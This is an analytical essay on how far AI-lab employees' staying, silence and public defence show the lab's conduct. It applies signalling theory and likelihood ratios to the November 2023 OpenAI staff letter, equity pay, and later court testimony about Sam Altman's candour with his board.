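# What employees who stay at an AI lab and defend it reveal about its conduct

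## What can anyone learn from employees who stay?

An AI lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, builds advanced artificial intelligence systems. Outsiders see little of what happens inside one, so journalists, regulators and the public look to its employees for clues. Many observers treat a researcher's resignation in protest as evidence that something is wrong. Far more employees stay, usually keeping quiet but occasionally defending the lab in public. In November 2023, for example, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the company brought back its dismissed chief executive, Sam Altman. Such behaviour may also be evidence, but it is harder to interpret.

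An outsider wants to judge the lab's conduct, which here means whether the lab and its leaders are candid with their board and the public, whether they keep their safety commitments, and how they treat staff who object. It doesn't include the quality of the products, the prospects of the business, or how pleasant the office is. Employees care a good deal about those things, so they can be devoted to a lab for reasons that have little to do with its conduct. Many employees also see only a small part of that conduct. An engineer on a consumer app, for example, may not know what the chief executive told the board last month.

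### Staying, silence and defence

A loyalty signal is anything current staff do that looks like support for the lab. The term covers three behaviours that people often treat as one.

When employees stay, it shows that they still prefer the job as a whole, with its pay, colleagues, interest and prestige, to their alternatives. Silence, meaning no public criticism, fits almost any state of mind, including contentment, ignorance, fear and indifference, and a silent employee may be arguing fiercely inside the lab. Only employees who defend the lab, by speaking or signing in its favour where outsiders can see, make claims about it. If a defender writes that the leadership kept a particular promise, someone can check whether it did.

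The three also don't always occur together in practice. An employee can stay and object loudly in meetings or, more rarely, stay and criticise the lab in public. Another can resign and never say why. Counting every employee as a supporter treats someone who objects in meetings as the same kind of witness as someone who writes an admiring post.

Staying is the weakest of these as evidence because it is the default. Leaving takes a decision, and usually means looking for other work, losing income or status, and parting from a team. A departure shows that an employee's reasons for going outweighed these drawbacks, but not what the reasons were, since many people leave for a better offer or a different city. Staying shows only that any reasons for going weren't strong enough. When leaving would mean giving up a great deal, employees who think the leaders are dishonest and employees who admire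 them will both stay.

Some critics even stay because the conduct worries them. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that makes members put off leaving and gives them more reason to speak up in the meantime. Hirschman's later article *Exit, Voice, and the State* describes exit and voice as the two main "activist" reactions to discontent. Other discontented people may do nothing, and an outsider cannot tell them from the contented. Loyalty in Hirschman's sense is also a feeling, whereas a loyalty signal is only behaviour, so a loyal member may be the one causing trouble internally while a colleague with no attachment signs any letter of support that circulates.

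### When an act is believable

If the same behaviour can come from very different people, an observer needs to know which behaviours separate them. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who cannot tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring. In his example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education raises nobody's productivity, but y units of it cost the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it, and so does not get it. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so does. The employer can then infer productivity from education, and the same is true for any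 requirement between 1 and 2.

The separation fails if education costs both groups the same, because both then make the same choice and the diploma doesn't distinguish them. It also fails if the requirement is too low. At 0.8 units, less productive workers who study keep 1.2, more than the 1 they would get without studying, so everybody studies even though education still costs the two groups different amounts.

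Both failures have counterparts at an AI lab. An act is a costly signal, in the sense that matters here, only if it is especially burdensome for people who do not mean it. If signing a letter in support of the leadership is as easy for an employee who doubts the leaders as for one who trusts them, both will sign. If the doubter feels some discomfort (Spence counted psychic costs along with money and time) but stands to gain a great deal from the letter's success, both will still sign. Spence also cautioned in a footnote that a characteristic can be a good signal of one ability and useless as a signal of another. Similarly, a letter might be decent evidence that staff want their old boss back but very poor evidence that he had been candid with the board.

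### The likelihood ratio

Spence described the employer's learning as a passage from "prior to posterior", that is, from the belief held before the new information to the belief held after it. The same procedure puts a number on a loyalty signal. The number is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the signal if the lab's conduct is good, divided by its probability if the conduct is bad. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the odds by the ratio:

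odds of good conduct afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The signal is strong evidence of good conduct if the ratio is well above 1, and strong evidence against it if the ratio is well below 1. A ratio of 1 means the signal was equally likely whether the lab behaved well or badly, so it is not evidence either way, however impressive it looks.

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks a lab's conduct is equally likely to be good or bad, so the odds of good conduct are 1 to 1. Mass support from staff has a probability of 0.6 if conduct is good and 0.4 if it is bad. When hundreds of employees sign in support of the lab, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1. The observer's belief in good conduct rises from 50% to 60%, a small but real increase.

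With these figures, a lack of support would have changed the belief by as much as support did. If the staff had not rallied, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.6 and the belief would have dropped to 40%. But when staff are likely to rally whether the lab behaves well or badly, a lack of support is stronger evidence than support. For example, if the probability that staff rally is 0.95 at a lab that behaves well and 0.85 at one that behaves badly, their support raises the belief only to about 53%. If they don't rally, the ratio is 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, and the belief falls to 25%.

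| Invented case | Support if conduct is good | Support if conduct is bad | Belief after support | Belief after no support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support is uncertain | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| Support is likely either way | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Support is costly to fake | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |

This lopsidedness comes from expecting the support, not from the particular numbers chosen. An observer who expects support has already allowed for most of it, so their belief can rise only a little when it comes but falls much further when it doesn't. In the middle row, support comes nine times in ten and raises the belief by a little under three points, while its absence, one time in ten, lowers the belief by twenty-five. Weighted by how often they happen, the two movements cancel. Someone who wants to learn about a lab from its staff should therefore pay close attention to a rally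 that does not happen, or to the few people who decline to join one.

The same reasoning applies to a single employee's decision to stay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10% of staff leave a well-behaved lab in a given year and 20% leave a badly behaved one. An employee is then about 1.1 times as likely (0.9 / 0.8) to stay at the well-behaved lab as at the badly behaved one, and half as likely to leave. One person's leaving is therefore much stronger evidence about a lab's conduct than one person's staying.

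The ratios for separate signatures can be multiplied together only if the signatures are independent once conduct is taken as given. A hundred such signatures with a ratio of 1.1 each would give odds of nearly 14,000 to 1 in favour of good conduct. But colleagues who read the same messages, hold the same shares and can see one another's names on the list are far from independent. If one common cause would have produced all hundred signatures whatever the leaders had done, the hundred together are about as much evidence as one.

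### How labs pay their staff

The most obvious common cause is pay. Besides a salary, staff at the big labs commonly receive equity, meaning an ownership stake in the company or a claim on its profits. A modest grant can become a fortune if the lab prospers and may be worth nothing if it collapses.

Employees receive their grant in instalments, on a schedule known as vesting. Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that a new hire usually waits a year for the first 25%, a wait known as the cliff. If a grant worth $4 million vests over four years, an employee who quits after eleven months gets nothing, while one who quits a month later gets $1 million. An employee who has stayed two years owns half the grant and would forfeit the other $2 million by leaving. So at almost any date, employees have a financial reason to stay, whether or not the leaders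 have behaved well.

OpenAI has ended its vesting cliff, the minimum time new employees must work before they receive any equity. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relays a report that the company cut the wait from the standard twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait altogether. xAI had made a similar change that summer. According to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), the stated purpose was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived. A recruit who dislikes what they find can now also leave in the fifth month without forfeiting all their equity, so staying through the first year should be slightly better evidence about the lab's conduct than it used to be, although employees still have a financial reason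 to wait for later instalments.

Employees with vested equity still have to sell it to get cash, which is hard when no stock exchange lists the company's shares. They usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from employees. Fortune (2024) noted that such sales had become more important to technology workers as fewer companies went public. One example is Anthropic's sale in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported the plan and the price. Outlook Business's *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* added that outside investors would buy the shares, and that current and former employees with at least a year's service could sell.

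Anthropic staff sold fewer shares than investors had hoped. *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (SightsIn Plus, 2026) plausibly attributes their reluctance to optimism about the company. That optimism is about the share price, though, and an employee who expects the price to rise has a reason to hold shares even if the company's leaders have broken every promise they made.

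Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) cites reports that about 5,300 employees held a combined $232 billion in equity, or roughly $44 million each on average. Holdings varied widely, and *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) put at least 400 early hires at $100 million or more. Much of this wealth is subject to lock-ups, agreements that bar insiders from selling until set dates, according to *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026). Employees could sell some shares on the first day, and the rest become available for sale in stages over about a year. By the third day of trading, the price had fallen a fifth below where it opened.

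As the lock-ups end, staying may become easier to interpret, since people who can sell their shares need the job less. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo asked in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* whether they would leave. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about AI workers putting money ahead of mission. Spence's model suggests that the interview question reveals little by itself, because a candidate who came for the money can give the right answer almost as easily as one who did not.

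Three things make employees' loyalty weaker evidence about a lab's conduct by moving its likelihood ratio towards 1. They are money, pressure from colleagues and managers, and survivorship bias, which arises when an observer counts only the people who remain.

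## What did OpenAI's staff sign in November 2023?

The best-known show of loyalty in the AI industry is a letter that nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed on Monday 20 November 2023, three days after the board dismissed Sam Altman. Its text is narrower than a vote of confidence in him, and the staff signed it during a negotiation.

### From dismissal to reinstatement

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman sat on the board, as did Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman. The other four directors were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. On Thursday 16 November, these four signed a document ending Altman's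 employment, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), which draws on evidence from a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday, the directors told Altman their decision and published it. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2023), they explained that after a review they had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board in doing its job. They gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an executive. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three senior researchers were leaving too.

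Over the weekend Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, joined other investors in pressing the board to take Altman back. *OpenAI*, a chronology the blogger Zvi compiled on Monday, lists two deadlines for the directors to resign, 5 pm on Saturday and on Sunday. According to press reports, the directors agreed in principle to resign, but the talks stalled over who would replace them and whether they had to publicly clear Altman of wrongdoing. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The directors gave her job to Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

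By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had papers ready for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 court documents from the Musk case. Just before midnight on Sunday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, "together with colleagues", to lead a new research team. News of the staff letter broke a few hours later.

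The directors held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks said they were ready to test whether staff would really quit, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Late on Tuesday 21 November, before the staff's threat was tested, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. He had proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo as its members, with Taylor handling an investigation into the dismissal. Fortune (2023) judged that the threat of losing the staff ended the board's resistance.

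### How many people signed

Reports of the number of signatures range from about 500 to more than 750, mostly because the count rose throughout Monday and reporters recorded it at different times. VentureBeat updated its story as more employees signed. ABC News's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600 signatures, and a day later Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725.

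| When | Signatures | Share of 770 staff | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before 6 am | 505 | 66% | VentureBeat |
| Monday, no hour given | nearly 600 | 78% | Zahn |
| Monday, no hour given | about 650 | 84% | Zvi |
| Monday, 1:27 pm | 700 | 91% | VentureBeat |
| Monday, end of day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |
| Tuesday | at least 725 | 94% | Good Morning America |

Tuesday's figure is lower than Monday night's 747, but it is only a minimum. Field, writing in 2026, gives the number as more than 750. If 747 is right, 23 people had not signed by the end of Monday.

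The letter mentions the "newly announced Microsoft subsidiary", so that wording must date from after Nadella's post just before midnight. Unless staff had signed an earlier draft, the first 505 signed overnight, in about six hours.

### What the signers wrote

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the letter in full. The signers demanded that every current director resign, that the board first appoint two new "lead independent directors", such as Bret Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and that it reinstate Altman and Brockman. Sutskever signed the letter while he was still a director.

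The signers made their threat twice, the second time more strongly. They first wrote that they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, which committed them to nothing. Two sentences later they promised, without giving a date, that "We will take this step imminently, unless" the board gave way. A signer could have cited the first sentence to justify staying or the second to justify leaving. Press reports tended to use only one of the two. Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023) reported that about 500 employees said they would resign, while FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quoted the softer wording.

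Most of the letter criticises the directors. The signers wrote that "the process" by which the board had dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as a director had jeopardised their work and undermined the mission. They accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and of replacing Murati against the company's interests. They also alleged that the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Overall, they judged that the directors lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees".

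The employees did not deny in their letter that Altman had been less than candid with the board. They came closest when they complained that, despite many requests for specific facts, the directors had "never provided any written evidence" for their allegations. That complaint covers only written evidence and leaves open what the directors had said aloud. Fung, in *505 OpenAI employees threaten to quit*, paraphrased it more broadly for CNN as a failure to provide sufficient evidence.

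Altman's name appears three times in the letter: as the man the board terminated, as joint head of the Microsoft subsidiary, and as someone the board must reinstate. The signers did not call him honest or describe his conduct. They also did not ask for the statement clearing him that had reportedly held up the weekend's talks. They praised OpenAI's "leadership team", but for what it did after his dismissal.

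Asking for Altman back implies some view of the charge against him, but an outsider cannot tell from the letter which view a signer held. A signer may have thought the charge was false, true but minor, or true and serious but less bad than the company's collapse. People with any of these views could have signed in good conscience.

### A threat that cost little to make

The people running the negotiation used the letter as a bargaining move. Field reports that in text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning, Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". By early Monday she was more hopeful, and told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning now that Sutskever had signed "our petition". Ordinary signers may not have known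 that Altman, whose return the letter demanded, was discussing when to deliver it.

Because the threat was conditional, a signer would have to leave only if the board refused. The expected cost of signing was roughly

chance that the board refuses × chance that the signer then leaves × loss from leaving

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee would lose $1 million by leaving, that there is a one-in-four chance the board refuses, and that the employee would then leave half the time. The expected loss from signing is 0.25 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $125,000. For an employee who has no intention of leaving, the 0.5 becomes zero, so signing risks only some embarrassment. This reverses Spence's costly signal, because the people who meant the threat bore most of the risk.

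Someone who signed this conditional threat probably preferred an OpenAI with Altman and a new board to one with Shear and the old board. That preference was about the company's future, so it doesn't establish whether the directors' charge about the past was true.

The threat was also collective. One employee who threatens to resign takes a risk, but a board can hardly punish 700 of them, and each new signature made the directors more likely to give in before anyone had to leave. Refusing to sign also became less attractive, since an employee who stayed behind might have been left with few colleagues and shares worth little, which staff had been expecting to sell within weeks. An employee who signed on Monday afternoon, with 700 names already on the list, took much less of a risk than one who signed before dawn. The later signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what anyone thought of Altman,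 even before allowing for pressure from colleagues, and the rise from 505 signatures to 747 should hardly change the view of an observer who already knew about the 505.

The threat also wasn't binding. Signers didn't have to hand in their notice and would have faced no penalty for staying. Brockman and the researchers who resigned on Friday left before Microsoft had announced any offer, and they didn't make their departure depend on the board's answer, so their resignations are much better evidence of strong feeling than signing the letter. But they resigned within hours of the dismissal, too soon for anyone to have looked into the charge, so their resignations mainly show attachment to Altman or anger at the board. Nobody knows how many of the 747 signers would have left, because the board gave way first. Wccftech later relayed a report in which a former employee called the move to Microsoft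 a bluff.

Microsoft's offer reduced the loss from leaving, the last term in the calculation. The signers wrote that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. According to GeekWire, Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. Staff may not have known those terms on Monday morning, but they had other options. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) described rival companies courting them, and Salesforce publicly offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned. If such offers cut the loss in the example from $1 million to $100,000, the expected cost of signing falls from $125,000 to $12,500.

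The job offer made the staff's threat to leave more credible to the directors, since people with a good job waiting are more likely to go. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. But such people also need less conviction to threaten to leave, so the offer made the letter weaker evidence to outsiders that the staff trusted Altman.

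OpenAI's employees were discontented before Microsoft offered them jobs, so Microsoft did not manufacture the revolt. Nadella testified that he made the offer because employees were already planning to leave en masse. In an email that weekend, his chief technology officer mentioned a "whole horde" of them promising Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

### What the signers could know

By Monday morning an ordinary employee had very little information about why the board had removed Altman. Friday's announcement had one sentence about candour. On Sunday the directors stood by their decision and cited Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board", again without an example. Shear added on X that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety, which had been a popular theory, but he gave no other reason. Nadella, with billions of dollars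 at stake, told the court in 2026 that he could not get clear answers from the directors either, according to Courthouse News. Toner did not give an extensive public account until May 2024, six months after the staff had signed (Fortune, 2024).

Employees are also badly placed to judge this kind of charge. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. An engineer could have worked on that launch without knowing whether Altman, the chief executive, had mentioned it to the board. The engineer would not have learned this from years of pleasant dealings with Altman, although those dealings might reasonably have made a vague accusation harder to believe.

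How much the signers knew matters more to the letter's value as evidence than any feature of their threat to quit. If most of them would have had the same scraps of information whether or not the board's charge against Altman was true, they would have signed in much the same numbers either way. The letter would then be little evidence about his candour, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

At least two signers knew far more. Murati, the interim chief executive, whose name came first on the list, had texted Altman hours earlier that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Sutskever joined the complaint that the board had provided no written evidence, although he had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", as he confirmed in testimony that Fortune (2026) reported. He had voted for the dismissal as a director, and he posted that he deeply regretted his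 part in it. The post did not withdraw the allegation, and he later testified that he had signed to keep the company from being destroyed. Most of his colleagues could not have known about the memo, and they could naturally have taken Murati's signature and Sutskever's regret as signs that the case against Altman had collapsed.

An OpenAI employee with no shares, no fear of colleagues and no special fondness for Altman might still have signed. The directors had made a grave accusation against him and for three days refused to support it. They had also appointed an interim chief executive and replaced her within the same weekend. An employee could believe, without thinking Altman innocent, that the directors owed the company an explanation for dismissing him, or that they should not be in charge if they could not give one. The letter's accusations fit this reading well, since nearly all of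 them concern what the directors did from Friday onwards.

Others in different positions reached the same verdict on the process. Shear, the board's choice as chief executive, promised to investigate a process that he said had "seriously damaged our trust", according to PYMNTS. Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, wrote publicly that the board should resign. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* recounts that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another employee, refused to sign but agreed that the directors should go. He objected that the letter did not call for an independent new board. The signers had asked for two independent directors and left any other seats open.

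The demand to reinstate Altman is harder to explain if the signers were sincere. Anger at an unexplained dismissal would justify asking for the evidence, or for Altman to be suspended during an inquiry. The signers asked for neither, although Shear promised an independent investigation within his first month. They could have replied that a month was too long. Rivals were already recruiting their colleagues, Microsoft had hired their former chief executive, and if an inquiry had cleared him in December, there might have been no company for him to return to. On that view, they wanted Altman back because he could hold OpenAI together, and they were much better placed to judge that than what he had told the board.

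## Did those who signed believe the chief executive had behaved well?

At least two of those who signed did not believe Altman had behaved well. In April and May 2026 a federal court in Oakland, California, heard *Musk v. Altman*, in which Elon Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves from an organisation he had funded as a charity. Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman was untrustworthy, so they questioned his former colleagues about the week of the dismissal. Three of them had signed the staff letter: Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety. Sutskever and Murati described dishonesty by Altman that they already knew about, or believed had happened, when they signed. All three said they wanted him back because they feared for the company.

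### Three signers under oath

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. At a deposition in October 2025, part of which appears in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. When that time came, the outside directors asked him for evidence, and he sent them his 52-page memo, which also accused Altman of undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He testified that the action he had thought appropriate was "Termination". He did not send the memo to Altman because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, would "find a way to make them disappear".

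Sutskever signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed, three days after the board removed Altman as Sutskever had wished, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. In his deposition, Sutskever described a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Helen Toner replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was one of them. That weekend the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which made Sutskever "very unhappy".

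The danger of collapse or a merger with a rival was the same whether or not Sutskever's memo was right. He would have had the same reason to sign even if he had thought Altman was honest, so his signature is not evidence of Altman's honesty. He could also sincerely agree with the letter's attack on the directors' competence. In court he still defended his reasons for dismissing Altman, but faulted his fellow directors for rushing, for inexperience and for taking poor legal advice, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

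Murati was the first to sign, yet she had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) describes her recorded deposition, which the jury watched in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had excused a new model from review by the deployment safety board, an internal body. When a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the review.

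Her wider complaint was that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She said OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She called her criticisms "completely management related", so her opinion of him was probably milder than Sutskever's. She apparently thought that he was sometimes deceptive but that OpenAI still needed him.

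Few of the people who signed below Murati can have known how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team about this. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind".

Campbell's case is different because the press accounts of her testimony do not report her calling Altman dishonest. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. By signing, she threatened to move to Microsoft herself, hoping that the threat would prevent that outcome.

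The signers won a change of directors, but she also worried that the new ones lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She left OpenAI after it dissolved her team in 2024. An outsider would have been wrong to read her signature as confidence in Altman, or even as approval of everything the letter demanded.

Other employees gave similar reasons much sooner, though anonymously. In December 2023 Business Insider interviewed current and former staff, and two other outlets summarised its report. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) quotes a former employee who called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Another person said that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that a lot of money was at stake. Few wanted to work at Microsoft, which one current employee described as the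 biggest and slowest of the large technology companies. Sohail adds in *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* that Microsoft had so far promised only verbally to match their pay.

The threat may have been only partly a bluff. DailyAI also reports that, according to insiders, staff were ready to leave but planned to join other AI start-ups. If so, they were bluffing only about where they would go. Either way, they had signed a promise to follow Altman to a company that few of them wanted to join.

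### How many signers thought like this?

Three witnesses and an unknown number of anonymous sources are very few out of 747 signers, and they are not a random sample. Musk's lawyers looked for people whose evidence would hurt Altman, so they had no use for a signer who admired him and thought the board's charge absurd. There may have been hundreds of such signers. The testimony cannot show what most signers thought, but it does show that some people signed without thinking well of Altman's conduct.

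All but 23 of about 770 employees had signed by Monday night, so one name on the letter reveals very little about that person's opinion. At most 23 employees who distrusted Altman can have stayed off the list, and any others must have signed. The table shows how much an outsider would learn from hearing that a particular employee had signed, for three invented levels of distrust. I assume that all 23 distrusted him, because that gives each signature as much meaning as possible.

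| Staff who distrusted Altman | Of these, how many signed | Chance that any employee trusted him | Chance that a signer trusted him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 (10%) | 54 | 90% | 92.8% |
| 231 (30%) | 208 | 70% | 72.2% |
| 385 (50%) | 362 | 50% | 51.5% |

However many employees distrusted the chief executive, knowing that someone signed can raise the estimated chance that they trusted him by no more than about three percentage points, because only 3% of the staff did not sign. The real increase was probably smaller. Some of the 23 non-signers may have been on holiday, and Leopold Aschenbrenner refused because of the letter's terms.

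It would have been harder to get 97% of employees to sign the letter if most of them had thought Altman a liar, so the number of signatures is some evidence that they didn't. How strong that evidence is depends on whether employees who did think so had other reasons to sign, as Sutskever did when he signed out of fear for the company.

Sutskever misjudged his colleagues. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about Altman's dismissal, although he had been considering it for a year. The staff may have been fonder of Altman than Sutskever had realised, or they may equally have been more afraid of losing the company. Some may also have heard Altman and Brockman's side first. McCauley testified that the directors received reports of the two men phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

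Some former employees have since accused Altman or the company of deceiving staff. In a court filing by twelve of them in the Musk case, one wrote that OpenAI's charter and mission had been "a facade to manipulate its workforce and the public" (Fortune, 2025). This is weaker evidence about the letter than Sutskever's memo, because it is not known whether he signed the letter, and he said his conviction had grown with later events.

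### Rival interests and old memories

Sutskever and Murati now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Murati later founded Thinking Machines Lab. Both might benefit if customers, investors or researchers came to distrust Altman. They were also recalling events from years earlier, and each had reason to make an awkward change of sides look better.

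Sutskever's interests conflicted, however. He still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he could lose a lot of money if his testimony damaged the company. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. And he helped OpenAI on the central issue of the lawsuit by testifying that Musk had never negotiated special promises in return for his donations. Campbell, whom Musk's side had called, also said that his own AI company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

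The most damaging opinions were written down before the letter, which makes the passage of time less important. Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, when he had no rival company. In September 2022, Murati had sent Altman a list of complaints, which Field quotes. She objected that he told her things that seemed to conflict and that she heard his concerns from other people, though she did not call him a liar.

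The witnesses had to recall why they signed, and they may well have flattered themselves. Sutskever said he was not worried about his equity that weekend, but nobody can check that. Even if he signed for the money, or because he was frightened of his colleagues, he would still have signed without thinking well of Altman's conduct, so the conclusion about his signature would be the same.

That conclusion would change only if Sutskever had come to believe by Monday that Altman was honest. There is some evidence that he did. He publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, and Fortune (2024) reported that when he left OpenAI in May 2024 he endorsed Altman and its other leaders, writing that he was confident they would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". However, he testified in 2025 that he had learned no facts that changed his view of the safety-review episode, which his memo had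 cited as an example of Altman lying. In court in 2026 he explained that he had supported the dismissal because executives could not do their work without correct information. He may have wavered in between, but the simpler explanation is that he thought Altman untruthful throughout and was being gracious when he left. If so, neither his signature nor his farewell is a good guide to his opinion.

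### What later inquiries found about Altman's conduct

Sutskever and Murati could have been mistaken about Altman. The first formal inquiry began in December 2023, when a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, whom Altman had proposed as directors during the negotiations, chose the firm. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but not the report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024).

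According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns. This supports much of what the staff had written about the process. But WilmerHale also found that the directors had the authority to dismiss him, and that their announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". In other words, the directors had not used the charge about candour to hide another motive. Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith.

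None of this settles whether the charge was true, because the directors could have given their reasons honestly and still been wrong about Altman. WilmerHale ruled out several other concerns as the cause of the dismissal, including product safety, the company's finances, and statements to investors, customers and business partners. That list does not include statements to the board, which were the subject of the original accusation. The lawyers concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but a board may keep a chief executive after a serious lapse as well as a small one. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the company had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

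The two outside directors who lost their seats were more specific at the trial. Toner said that no single event had led to the dismissal, and described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and, according to Atkins (2026) in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, of a "toxic culture of lying". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes some of the incidents behind such complaints. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the company's new model. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. They were surprised to learn that he personally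 owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, though he said that he did not benefit from it.

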